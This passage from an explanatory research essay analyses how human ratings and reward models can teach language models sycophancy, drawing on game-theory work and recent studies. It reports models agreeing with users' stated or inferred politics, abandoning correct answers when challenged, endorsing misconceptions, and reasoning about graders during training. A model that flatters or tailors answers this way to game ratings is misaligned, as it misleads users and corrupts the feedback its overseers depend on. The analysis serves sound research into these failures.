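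Economists have studied a similar problem faced by politicians and firms that must talk to several audiences. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows which of two situations is real and describes it to two listeners. The talk is "cheap" because the speaker gives up nothing by talking and nobody can verify what is said. Each listener then acts on what they believe, and the speaker cares about both actions.

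A speaker gains v₁ in situation 1 and v₂ in situation 2 by convincing one listener of the truth instead of a lie. The same gains with the other listener are w₁ and w₂. Honest talk with either listener in private requires both gains with that listener to be at least zero. When both listeners hear the same statement, honesty requires only that the sums v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ be at least zero.

Suppose v₁ = 3, v₂ = −1, w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 3. In private, the speaker is tempted to lie to one listener in situation 2 and to the other in situation 1, so neither listener can believe the speaker. In public, the speaker gains 2 from honesty in both situations. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. They suggest the example of a politician who can't credibly take sides in private with either liberals or conservatives, but may be able to do so in front of both.

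An evenly split rating pool penalises one-sided answers in much the same way. Compared with the balanced answer, an answer in favour of rent control gains b − c from a supporter and loses b + c from an opponent. If both read it, the total is −2c, because the bonus and the penalty cancel and only the loss of quality remains. But if each reads an answer favouring their own side, the total is 2(b − c), a gain of one point in the example.

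A second audience can also make a speaker less honest, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Someone writing a letter of recommendation may be less frank if the candidate will read it. A large, strongly biased majority can have the same effect in a rating pool. Suppose 90% of raters have a b of 1.5 and the other 10%, who hold the opposite view, have a b of 0.5. If a model were answering only the minority, it would do best with the balanced answer, which scores 7, while a tailored one scores 6.5. But if everyone must see the same answer, siding with the majority averages 7.3, which beats the balanced answer's 7. Showing all raters one answer therefore helps only if the pool is reasonably balanced.

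*Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) models an election in which the speaker has more power over what voters learn. A campaign decides in advance what it will reveal in each situation, and rational voters revise their beliefs accordingly. Private messages can't do worse than public ones, because the campaign can always send everyone the same private message. Castiglioni and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the best private messages. They also prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient method can guarantee even a rough approximation to the best public one. This impossibility result concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't mean that pleasing a mixed audience is always difficult.

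*On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (2019) notes that private persuasion works only if voters don't compare what they heard. That condition may be unrealistic in an election, but raters normally don't see the answers other raters got.

Titova's *Targeted Advertising in Elections* shows that a challenger can win over voters with opposing preferences without lying, by revealing different verifiable facts to each. Under simple majority rule, the challenger can win this way even when the status quo is exactly what the median voter wants. A model could likewise win over raters who disagree by giving each a different set of true statements, and a rater who checked every sentence would find no false statements.

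Public messages aren't always safe either. In an example from Castiglioni and colleagues, three voters each want a candidate to hold a different position, A, B or C. Each will vote for the candidate if the chance of getting the position they want is above three in eight. With no information the chance is one in three, so all three vote against. Suppose the true position is A and the campaign truthfully tells everyone that it isn't B. The voters who want A and C now each see an even chance, and the candidate wins by two votes to one. The same method works whatever the true position is.

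These results are theoretical, but in a laboratory experiment reported in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found that adding a second audience did change how a speaker and a listener communicated. Raters may be easier to please than the listeners in the theory, who know what the speaker wants and ignore statements they can't trust. *Persuading Strategic Voters* finds that private messages benefit the sender if people vote sincerely, but that the best strategy against sincere voters gives them a reason to stop voting sincerely. Similarly, a rater who knew that the model agreed with everyone would have reason to treat its agreement as uninformative. Cheng's participants don't seem to have been so wary, since they often called the affirming chatbot objective.

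Farrell and Gibbons also describe a boss who wants to keep two employees competing for one promotion. Naming the likely winner would drive the other away, so the boss reveals nothing and both stay. A model could likewise write an answer vague enough that raters on both sides think it agrees with them. That answer would get the bonus from every rater even if they all saw the same text. The rating formula leaves out this possibility because it treats an answer as unable to match two opposing views at once.

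### Changing the assumptions

A bias of 1.5 points is probably too large. Cheng and colleagues found a gap of at most 0.90 points between affirming and disapproving replies on a seven-point scale. If the replies were equally good, that gap is 2b in the formula, so b would be about 0.45, or 0.7 on a ten-point scale. It would be higher if the affirming replies were worse and people noticed. With b at 0.7, a model that loses a whole point of quality by taking sides can't gain from tailoring. If it loses a quarter of a point, it needs to guess the rater's side correctly about 68% of the time to break even. Small distortions are therefore more likely than blatant ones to raise a model's ratings.

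The formula also assumes that agreement raises a rating as much as disagreement lowers it. If people marked down answers that contradicted them but gave no bonus for agreement, a balanced answer would avoid the penalty without any loss of quality, and tailoring would never beat it. Comparing an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one is therefore more informative than comparing it with a disapproving one. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people found an agreeing chatbot more helpful than a neutral one, so at least some of the effect seems to be a bonus for agreement.

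If b differs between the two camps, even a balanced pool may not cancel the bias. Suppose supporters of rent control have a b of 3 and opponents have a b of 0.5. An answer in favour then gets 9 from supporters and 5.5 from opponents. In an evenly split pool, it averages 7.25 and beats the balanced answer. Ditto and colleagues measured nearly equal bias in American liberals and conservatives, which suggests that this is not a large problem for party politics in general, but it could be one on an issue that matters much more to one side.

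Differences between individuals can work against tailoring. If most raters again have a b of 1.5, but a fifth dislike being agreed with and have a b of −1, a model that agreed with everyone would get 7.5 from most raters and 5 from this fifth. Its average would be 7, the same as for honest answers. If it could identify the raters who dislike agreement and give them balanced answers instead, it would average 7.4. When bias varies, a model can score higher if it can predict how much a rater likes agreement as well as what they believe.

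Raters can reward agreement only if one of the answers they see agrees with them, and often none does. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models on everyday requests such as travel recommendations. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four answers from the same model contained none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression. People who hold those values would have had no answer that agreed with them. When the researchers told a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the set included those values much more often. Such sets make it easier to learn what different people want, but they also give raters more chances to reward agreement.

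Finally, c lowers ratings only to the extent that raters notice the lost quality. If they notice half of it, the break-even accuracy in the original example falls from 83% to 67%, and if they notice none, it falls to 50%. An obvious error raises the break-even accuracy. Someone who asks for a sum and can check it will probably take off far more than 1.5 points for a wrong total, however agreeable the answer is. Tailoring therefore raises ratings most where faults are hard to see, and raters may miss faults in answers they agree with, as Mahoney's reviewers seem to have done.

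## What the model can learn about the person rating it

Tailoring an answer raises its rating only if the model guesses the rater's view correctly often enough, about 83% of the time in the rent control example. In standard RLHF, neither the policy nor the reward model receives the rater's name, background or past ratings, so they can learn about an individual rater only from the text of the prompt.

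Some users state their opinions in the prompt, and others reveal them through their choice of words, such as "illegal immigrants" or "undocumented migrants". They may also mention a group they belong to, such as a political party. Earlier messages in the conversation can contain more clues. Many chatbots also keep a profile of each user, based on past chats or what the user entered in settings, and add it to the prompt automatically.

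### What each rating arrangement reveals

When contractors rate answers to a stranger's prompt, as OpenAI's mostly did for InstructGPT, the model may learn something about the stranger but learns nothing about the contractor. Suppose a landlord writes a prompt complaining about rent control and a tenant rates the answers. The model can match the landlord's opinion, but it cannot see the tenant's. Agreeing with the landlord then improves the rating only if the tenant shares that opinion or prefers answers that match it anyway.

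When raters write their own prompts, the model can learn about them from what they type. Anthropic's crowdworkers held conversations of several turns, so by the last turn the model had several messages from the rater. Some of those messages may have given a false impression of the rater, though. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, describe the workers as playing the part of a user, unlike the real users who vote on Chatbot Arena. A worker who needs something to talk about might argue for an opinion they don't hold, and wouldn't necessarily be pleased if the model agreed with it.

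Ordinary users probably reveal the most about themselves, because they ask about their own lives and their questions may come with a stored profile. If a developer trains on their thumbs-up ratings and keeps the profile attached to each conversation, the model can use it as a description of the rater.

| Who rates | Opinions and wording in the prompt | Earlier turns | Stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
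| Contractors judging customers' prompts | The customer's | The customer's, if any | Usually none |
| Crowdworkers who write their own prompts | The rater's | The rater's | Usually none |
| Ordinary users of a chatbot | The rater's | The rater's | Often the rater's |

### Opinions and group labels

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that language models repeatedly agreed with the user's preferred answer, as Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues recount in *Framing the Narrative* (2026). In tests that Sharma and colleagues published the following year, AI assistants also adapted longer, free-form answers to the user's stated views. They often abandoned a correct factual answer when the user merely asked whether they were sure.

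In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Fu, Meng and colleagues separated the effect of a user's stated opinion from the effect of the user's political group. They had GPT-4.1 write 450 policy dilemmas and, for each, a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one item, after stricter air-quality standards come in, investment in new renewable energy projects rises by 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs rise by 12%. Thirteen models commented on the news items in up to 200 words.

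In the baseline condition, the models received only the news. In the other conditions, they also received a first-person opinion, a description of the user's political group, or both. Three judge models, two of which were also among the 13, scored the comments from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). A model's score for right-leaning users minus its score for left-leaning users shows how much it adapts. The result is positive if the model moves towards the user's position and negative if it moves away.

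| Model | Distance from group label | Distance from stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

All 13 models moved towards the politics of the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Most also moved towards a stated opinion, but Qwen3-32B barely did (1.1), and Kimi-K2.5 leaned the opposite way from the user. Kimi almost certainly had to detect the user's opinion to do this, so a model can evidently recognize a view without agreeing with it.

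Models that responded strongly to one kind of information tended to respond weakly to the other, with a rank correlation of −0.76, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. With 13 models this figure is imprecise, but a test that used only stated opinions would clearly miss most of what Kimi does. The position of the information in the prompt doesn't explain the results. Fu and colleagues normally put the group description in the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, and the opinion in the user's message. When they swapped the two positions for two of the models, both effects remained.

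The group label also came with a summary of the Pew Research Center's profile of the group, including its politics, so the models had little to infer. The summary for "Faith and Flag Conservatives", for example, describes them as older, mostly white and aligned with the Republicans.

To test what happens when a description leaves politics out, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote 2,700 biographies of imaginary users, varying political ideology, race, gender, age and education, and had eight models answer survey questions after reading them. Calling the user liberal or conservative moved every model's answers towards that side. The average gap between answers to liberals and to conservatives ranged from 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. Race, gender, age and education had only small and inconsistent effects.

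Models seem to shift their answers substantially when a prompt contains political information, and much less when they would have to infer a person's politics from demographics. So a rater who mentions being 60 and having a degree probably won't change the model's answers much, even though age and education are related to voting.

The two newest commercial models in the biography test, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, had the smallest gaps (0.61 and 0.68), but both still adapted to the user. Claude Haiku 5.5 also initially refused about 18% of the questions. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left out a third commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, because it gave usable answers to only 59% of the questions and failed to answer more often when the user was conservative.

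Fu's judges also found that 18% of comments written without information about the user ignored trade-offs and treated one position as the only defensible one. This rose to 30% when the model was given a description of the user's group and 38% when it was given the user's stated opinion. The share that left out one side's facts rose from 9% to 20% and 28%, respectively. Raters are less likely to notice a slant in an answer that still includes both sides' facts. Tailoring to a person's group may therefore lower the model's ratings less than tailoring to their stated opinion, although Fu and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rate the comments for quality.

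### The wording of a question

People can reveal their politics without saying anything about themselves. To test this, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked ten models about ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some pairs of questions differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Other pairs differed in their assumptions, for example that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow.

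The models' answers usually moved towards the side whose language the prompt used. On average, changing the terms moved answers by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and changing the assumptions moved them by 1.14. Changing the terms alone made the seven models with downloadable weights switch sides in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 4.2% for the three commercial models. Among the commercial models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in fewer than 1%.

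This doesn't prove that the models were working out who had asked. A model might adopt the outlook that loaded terms convey without forming any idea of who wrote them. In the multiple-choice test of assumptions, the models rated their agreement with a statement, so a model that tended to agree with everything would also appear to side with whoever wrote it. That tendency can't be the whole explanation, because the assumptions had a larger effect on eight of the ten models when they wrote their own answers.

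An answer that follows a question's slant will please a rater who worded the question that way because they believe it, even if the model has inferred nothing about them. But people don't always choose their words for political reasons, and someone may write "illegal immigrants" only because their newspaper does. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote or adapted their own questions, so the experiment can't show how reliably real users' wording matches their opinions.

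The shifts were also uneven. For each topic, the researchers labelled one position "pro", which was also the position liberal biographies favoured. Compared with neutral survey questions, pro-side wording moved the models by 0.74 points, and anti-side wording by only 0.23 in the opposite direction. If ratings follow these shifts, one side would receive more of the agreement bonus than the other.

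### Earlier conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used conversations with real users instead of invented ones. Over two weeks, 38 American college students asked a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked two models to describe each student's political views based on the student's conversation. Of the students, 71% rated GPT-4.1 Mini's understanding of their politics as somewhat accurate, and 45% said the same of Claude Sonnet 4's.

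These percentages aren't directly comparable with the break-even accuracy. The students judged a paragraph about their politics in general, and a vague paragraph can seem accurate to many people. The models also often declined to guess, probably because questions about coursework or cooking give little evidence of a user's politics. Declining doesn't hurt a model much, since it can give those users balanced answers.

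The students also read pairs of answers in which a model explained a possible government policy on a subject such as immigration or taxes. The model wrote one answer with access to the student's conversation and the other without it. On average, access to the conversation made no significant difference to how closely the answer reflected the student's political views.

The researchers' estimates imply that an answer written with access to the conversation would reflect a student's views more closely if the model had inferred those views very accurately than if it had declined to guess them. The estimated gain was about 0.4 points on a four-point scale for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-4.1 Mini had less room to improve because the answers it wrote without the conversation already averaged 3.22.

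This is some of the most direct evidence of tailoring, because the students themselves judged how well the answers matched their views. The effect is modest, and the students whose politics were easy to infer may have differed from the rest in other ways. But no one told the models to suit the students' politics, and the conversations were mostly about other things.

A long conversation can also make a model more agreeable even when it contains no information about the user. Jain and colleagues gave five models personal disputes from Reddit in which readers had sided against the poster. They measured how often each model did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Filling the earlier conversation with unrelated, machine-written exchanges raised this rate by 5 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout.

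### Stored profiles

A one-paragraph profile can give the model what it might otherwise have to piece together from weeks of conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how models use such profiles. They wrote 3,298 messages in which an imaginary user makes a claim that a good answer might need to challenge, such as a dubious fact or a flattering opinion of themselves. A grading model checked whether each answer agreed with the claim when it should have corrected or qualified it. Its verdicts matched those of human experts about 92% of the time.

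Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the increase depended on whether the profile fitted the user.

| Information before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
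|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation about science and maths | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long conversation about science and maths, no profile | −1.45 |

The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. The models may have given less weight to much earlier information, and a personal conversation may have made the profile partly redundant. A personal conversation raised agreement even when it came from a different user, so that part of the effect can't come from knowing the individual. Perhaps personal talk of any kind makes models more accommodating.

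Jain and colleagues found much larger effects in the Reddit disputes when they used short memory profiles instead of the students' conversations. The share of answers that found no fault with the user rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

The disputes had happened to strangers on Reddit, so a student's profile had little bearing on who was in the right. The mismatched profile in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment was similar in that respect, but it had little effect. The instructions may explain the difference. The prompt that introduced the memory profile told the model to personalize its answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this mattered more than what the model knew about the student. Models that understood a student's personality better did not take the student's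 side significantly more or less often.

A model that has learned to side with whoever is asking doesn't need an accurate profile of the rater when the prompt already states the rater's position, because agreeing with it is enough to earn the higher rating. A profile is more useful when the prompt gives no opinion, such as when someone asks how to improve the world.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested ChatGPT with a Republican and a Democratic persona. They created the personas without naming a party, using four statements about gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They gave ChatGPT the statements through either its custom instructions (a settings page where users describe themselves) or its memory of past chats. They then asked eight questions on other subjects, each in a new chat.

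With custom instructions, ChatGPT gave the Republican persona a list of ways to improve the world that included secure borders and church programmes. The Democratic persona's list included climate action and education for girls and marginalized communities. ChatGPT had apparently used opinions on four subjects to predict what each persona would want to hear about other subjects. But the answers about recent scientific developments hardly differed, and those about the effects of climate change were broadly similar. Questions that allow many reasonable answers seem to leave more room for tailoring.

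The experiment was small, and the researchers asked most questions only once for each version of a persona, so chance explains some of the differences. Their measure of shared vocabulary provides little evidence of tailoring. Answers to the Republican persona shared 23% of their words between the version using memory and the one using custom instructions, while answers to the Republican and Democratic personas shared 24% when both used memory. The main evidence for tailoring is what the answers recommended, and a list that reflects someone's priorities isn't necessarily a worse answer.

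ChatGPT's memory was also patchy. It didn't store a statement that the researchers only repeated, even ten times. It recorded the Democratic persona's support for abortion rights after an eight-message discussion. The Republican persona argued against diversity programmes for 20 messages, but ChatGPT recorded that view only when told directly to remember it. A model that relies on such a memory may have much better information about some users' politics than about others'.

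Users can also signal how they feel about being contradicted, which would help a model avoid annoying the minority who prefer a challenge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied this signal in their messages to the models. Even before the researchers added any profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when users seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of the time when they seemed open to it.

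### What developers measure

Most of the models in these experiments are older than the strongest ones available in late 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, includes a newer test of political behaviour. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, and a grading model checks whether both requests in a pair get answers of similar depth and quality. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5.

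This test is only an approximate measure of tailoring. A model could get a perfect score by writing an excellent case for rent control for one person and an equally good case against it for another. That would be fair if both people had asked for a persuasive essay, but if both had asked whether rent control works, the model would be tailoring its answers in a way that earns an agreement bonus from each. Much of the improvement came from requests to argue a position or persuade the user, where taking a side is the task.

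Anthropic also measures how often an answer acknowledges opposing views. With the default instructions on the company's website, Fable 5.1 did this more often than any other recent Claude model. That is a better sign here, because an answer that presents both sides is harder to tailor to one reader. But unlike Bhattacharjee's test, this one doesn't compare the answers that users with different profiles get to the same question.

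The same document shows that models sometimes think about who or what will grade them. Early in its reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of its longer programming tasks, even though the prompts hadn't. By the end of training, the rate was about 5% in tasks concerned with alignment and helpfulness. Anthropic's counts also include cases where the model was thinking about a fixed scoring rule, which has no opinions to match. Even when a model expects a grade, it needs some clue to the grader's opinions to tailor its answer to them.

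### When the group's view isn't the person's

Shifting an answer towards the typical view of someone's group can move it away from that person's own view. If 80% of a group opposes rent control, a model that gives everyone in the group an answer against it will match the person's view 80% of the time, just short of the 83% it needs to break even in the original example.

Fu and colleagues found cases in which models relied more on a user's group than on what the user said. When a user whose profile said "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi-K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right and GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.8, even though the opinion was better evidence of the user's views than the profile. A rater in that position would probably feel misunderstood, so this kind of stereotyping could lower a model's ratings.

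More often, the models followed the stated opinion when they had both kinds of information. Having both didn't move them much further than the stronger of the two alone. Once a prompt contains a clear opinion, a profile that points the same way may add little. (The judges agreed less about these comments than about the others, so the exact sizes of the shifts are uncertain.)

A shift toward the rater's views may not be enough to please them. If a model's usual answer leans left, it can move to the right for a conservative and still end up to the left of them. The rating formula gives the full bonus for a match and the full penalty for a mismatch, but real answers can fall in between. The political experiments mostly measured how far answers moved, and their imaginary users couldn't say whether the answers ended up close enough to their views.

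These studies also tested finished models, so they can't show whether training on ratings caused the behaviour. To measure how much a clue about the rater's views raises a model's ratings, researchers would need real people with known views to rate answers written with and without the clue. Jain's political test came closest, but the students in it rated how similar the answers were to their own views rather than how good the answers were.

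## What a reward model learns from raters who disagree

Training can reward a model for tailoring its answers only if the reward model has learned from the raters' choices to favor agreement. It can learn this even from raters with opposing views, such as supporters and opponents of rent control, who choose opposite answers. The reward model scores each answer together with its prompt, so both groups' choices can teach it that a good answer matches what the author of the prompt thinks.

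### One rule from two camps

The following example is worked out from made-up numbers. Raters write their own prompts and include their opinion of rent control. Each rater then compares an answer in favour of rent control with an equally good answer against it, and 82% of the time picks the one that matches their view.

In the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. An answer that wins 82% of the time therefore has a reward 1.5 units above its rival's. If one rating point equals one unit of reward, b in the rating formula is 0.75, because the matching answer gains b and the other loses b. That is close to the 0.7 estimated from Cheng's experiments.

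Suppose the reward model can use two features of an answer. "Side" is +1 if the answer favours rent control and −1 if it opposes it. "Match" is +1 if the answer agrees with the opinion in the prompt and −1 if it disagrees. Then

reward = w₁ × side + w₂ × match

and training looks for the weights w₁ and w₂ that best predict the raters' choices. The table gives the average penalty, −ln P, that the reward model would incur if it relied on only one of the features.

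| Supporters and opponents in the pool | Answer for rent control wins | Answer matching the prompt wins | Penalty using side | Penalty using match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 82% | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 90% and 10% | 75% | 82% | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 100% and 0% | 82% | 82% | 0.48 | 0.48 |

In an evenly split pool, each side of the issue wins half the comparisons, so the side an answer takes doesn't help predict which answer a rater will choose. Whether that side matches the prompt still predicts the choice 82% of the time. The best fit therefore gives an answer's side a weight of w₁ = 0 and its match with the prompt a weight of w₂ = 0.75.

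If everyone in the pool supports rent control, every answer in favour of it also matches the view in the prompt, so the two features can't be distinguished in the data. The raters' choices only require w₁ and w₂ to add up to 0.75. A reward model that gave each feature half of this weight would score answers for and against rent control equally when an opponent of rent control asked the question.

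Adding opponents to the pool removes the ambiguity. This eliminates the preference for rent control itself, as developers hope, but the reward model also learns to score the answer against rent control 1.5 points higher whenever an opponent asks. In this example, the pool's diversity makes the rule "agree with the user" easy to learn.

Real rating pools rarely agree on everything, so the ambiguity is unlikely to last. Raters who all support rent control may be divided over gun control or homework. Even if a dataset contains only a few comparisons about each subject, together they can support a rule about agreement, provided the reward model treats them as similar.

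The result depends on how well the reward model can infer the rater's view from the prompt. If it inferred that view correctly only 70% of the time, answers that matched the inferred view would win 63% of comparisons, and the learned difference would fall from 1.5 to about 0.5. If the prompt gave no clue to the rater's view, the two camps' preferences would cancel and the difference would be zero.

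The camps also don't need to be equally biased. If the log-odds were 1.5 for supporters and 0.5 for opponents, the best fit would be w₁ = 0.25 and w₂ = 0.5. The reward model would then give a small bonus for favoring rent control and a larger one for agreeing with whoever asked.

### When agreement earns a higher reward

Shapira and colleagues give a general condition for this. They take a prompt that conveys the user's stance and divide the possible answers into those that endorse the stance and those that correct it. A mixed pair contains one answer of each kind. If P is the probability that raters prefer the endorsing answer in such a pair, the mixed-pair bias statistic is

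B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over all mixed pairs

with each answer weighted by how likely the starting model is to write it. B is positive if raters lean towards endorsement and negative if they lean towards correction. Comparisons between two endorsing answers don't enter the calculation, because they can't show whether endorsement is worth more than correction.

They prove that the average reward of endorsing answers exceeds that of correcting answers exactly when B is positive. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference between the two answers' rewards. Averaging these differences over all mixed pairs gives the average reward for endorsing minus the average reward for correcting, so B equals this difference.

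Raters can therefore choose the endorsing answer most of the time without producing a reward model that favours endorsement. Suppose 90% of endorsing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so obsequious that they win only 1% of the time. Endorsing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but B is about −0.09, because the obsequious answers lower it more than the others raise it.

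The theorem assumes a reward model with unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent. It also assumes that some set of Bradley-Terry rewards can reproduce the raters' choices exactly. A pool of raters with different preferences will often violate this second assumption, because their averaged choices usually form a pattern that no single set of rewards fits.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the reward model's target as an average over the changing states of raters who may be under strain from their work. They argue, without data, that a persistent shift in one direction remains after averaging, as the agreement bonus does when each rater reads an answer tailored to them.

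For imperfect fits, Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker result:

reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P, and δ is a margin that keeps all the probabilities away from 0 and 1. If every probability lies between 10% and 90% and the average error is 5 percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.56. A B of 1.5 would then guarantee a gap of at least 0.94, but a B of 0.3 would be too small to guarantee any gap. Shapira's team also constructed a case with only four possible answers in which B is 0.32 and the best-fitting reward model still scores correction slightly higher.

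B is defined separately for each prompt, so it can be positive both for a prompt that praises rent control and for one that condemns it, as in the example above, where it is 1.5 for both. Shapira's team concludes that a reward model can learn that agreement is good even from a dataset that covers both sides of an issue. The team defines sycophancy more narrowly, as agreement with a false stance, but opposing stances can both be false. For example, one user may believe that rent control never discourages building and another that it always does.

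### Testing reward models directly

Shapira and colleagues tested how often three public reward models trained on human comparisons favour agreement. Their prompts combined a factual question with a user's mistaken belief. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think so but aren't really sure. In others, the user challenges a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?"

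For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers got the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

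So these reward models favoured the true answer on most prompts, but on a substantial minority they would have trained a model toward the false one. Agreement with the user may not fully explain this. The researchers instructed the model to support the user and admit no doubt when it wrote endorsing answers, which could have made those answers more confident or encouraging. They didn't control for tone or length. A reward model might also have been wrong about the facts, and would then have scored the false answer higher whatever the user thought.

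Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test on the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. They collected 266 misconceptions, from "coronavirus was caused by 5G" to "the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational". The reward model preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception over a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the user's mistake, the reward model usually preferred the correction, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeing answer 45% of the time.

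The 95% figure therefore mostly reflects the low scores the reward model gave to answers without an explanation. The agreeing answers were also unusually good of their kind, since the researchers had used another reward model to select each one from 4,096 attempts. The result suggests how well a model skilled at flattery might score, but it probably overstates how often agreement wins among ordinary answers.

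A cleaner test changes only the user's opinion of the text. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) compares ratings of the same passage when the user says they like it and when they say they dislike it. Neither writing style nor factual ignorance can explain a difference, because the passage doesn't change. This test is also the closest to tailoring, which works only if the same answer gets different rewards from different users.

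The judge in that work was Gemma, a Google language model. It compared answers using the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, a set of principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. So a reward model's preference for agreement doesn't necessarily come from human raters, and replacing them with an AI may not remove it.

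### When the author is also the rater

Raters who favour an answer that endorses a mistake may be siding with the asker or may share the mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues call a preference for answers that match one's own belief self-agreement, and their conjecture about author-coupled labelling depends on it. People who write a mistaken belief into a prompt and then rate the answers almost always hold that belief, unless they are playing a part, while a stranger rating the same answers may not. So if self-agreement contributes much to B, reward models trained on people's ratings of answers to their own prompts should favour agreement more than those trained on strangers' ratings.

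Suppose, using the numbers from the rent control example, that one rater in five holds a misconception and all raters pick the answer that fits their own belief 82% of the time. If the people who hold the misconception rate the answers to their own prompts, the answer that endorses it wins 82% of comparisons. If randomly drawn raters judge those answers instead, it wins only 31%. On a political question that divides the raters evenly, using randomly drawn raters lowers the figure from 82% to 50%, and the reward model has no agreement rule to learn.

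Separating the roles doesn't help if raters side with the asker, and it does little for a misconception that nearly everyone holds.

Sharma's team tested how crowdworkers judge answers to prompts they hadn't written. Each pair contained an answer that agreed with a misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. Five workers judged each pair without being allowed to look anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

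So raters can prefer an answer that agrees with a mistake even when they have no personal stake in the prompt. But we can't tell why from this experiment. Some workers may have shared the misconception, since many people think the sun looks yellow from space. Others may have had no opinion until a persuasive answer convinced them. In either case, they wouldn't have been siding with the asker. The experiment also had no comparison group of people rating answers to their own prompts, so the conjecture remains untested.

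### What Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred

Recorded preferences are another kind of evidence, because they come from people doing ordinary rating work. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's crowdworker data. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more empathetic or better written. One feature was which answer better matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences.

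The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and predicts the rater's choice from the weighted sum. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices they had set aside for testing, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. So the features captured most of what a reward model could learn from these choices.

Matching the user's views was one of the features that best predicted raters' choices. This held when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or one of the other features, though in some of these checks an authoritative tone was a better predictor. Raters also favored truthful answers, all else being equal.

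We would expect this pattern from the rent control example. The feature describes only how an answer relates to its prompt, not any particular opinion, and it still helped predict choices after the researchers pooled everyone's ratings.

But the effect was small. A single feature changed the probability of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, which would turn an even contest into 56% to 44%. The log-odds are then 0.24, compared with 1.5 in the example. With an effect this small, tailoring would raise an answer's reward only if taking a side otherwise lowered it by less than 0.12 points, even if the model knew every rater's view. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because GPT-4's labels contain errors and the researchers' method pulls weak effects towards zero.

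The feature's broad definition makes its effect harder to interpret. GPT-4 labeled which answer agreed better with the user's stated or implied "preferences, biases, and beliefs." If a user says they prefer vegetarian recipes and gets one, the answer matches a preference but isn't sycophantic. Some of the measured effect must come from raters who rewarded an assistant for doing what they asked.

### Agreement the user deserved

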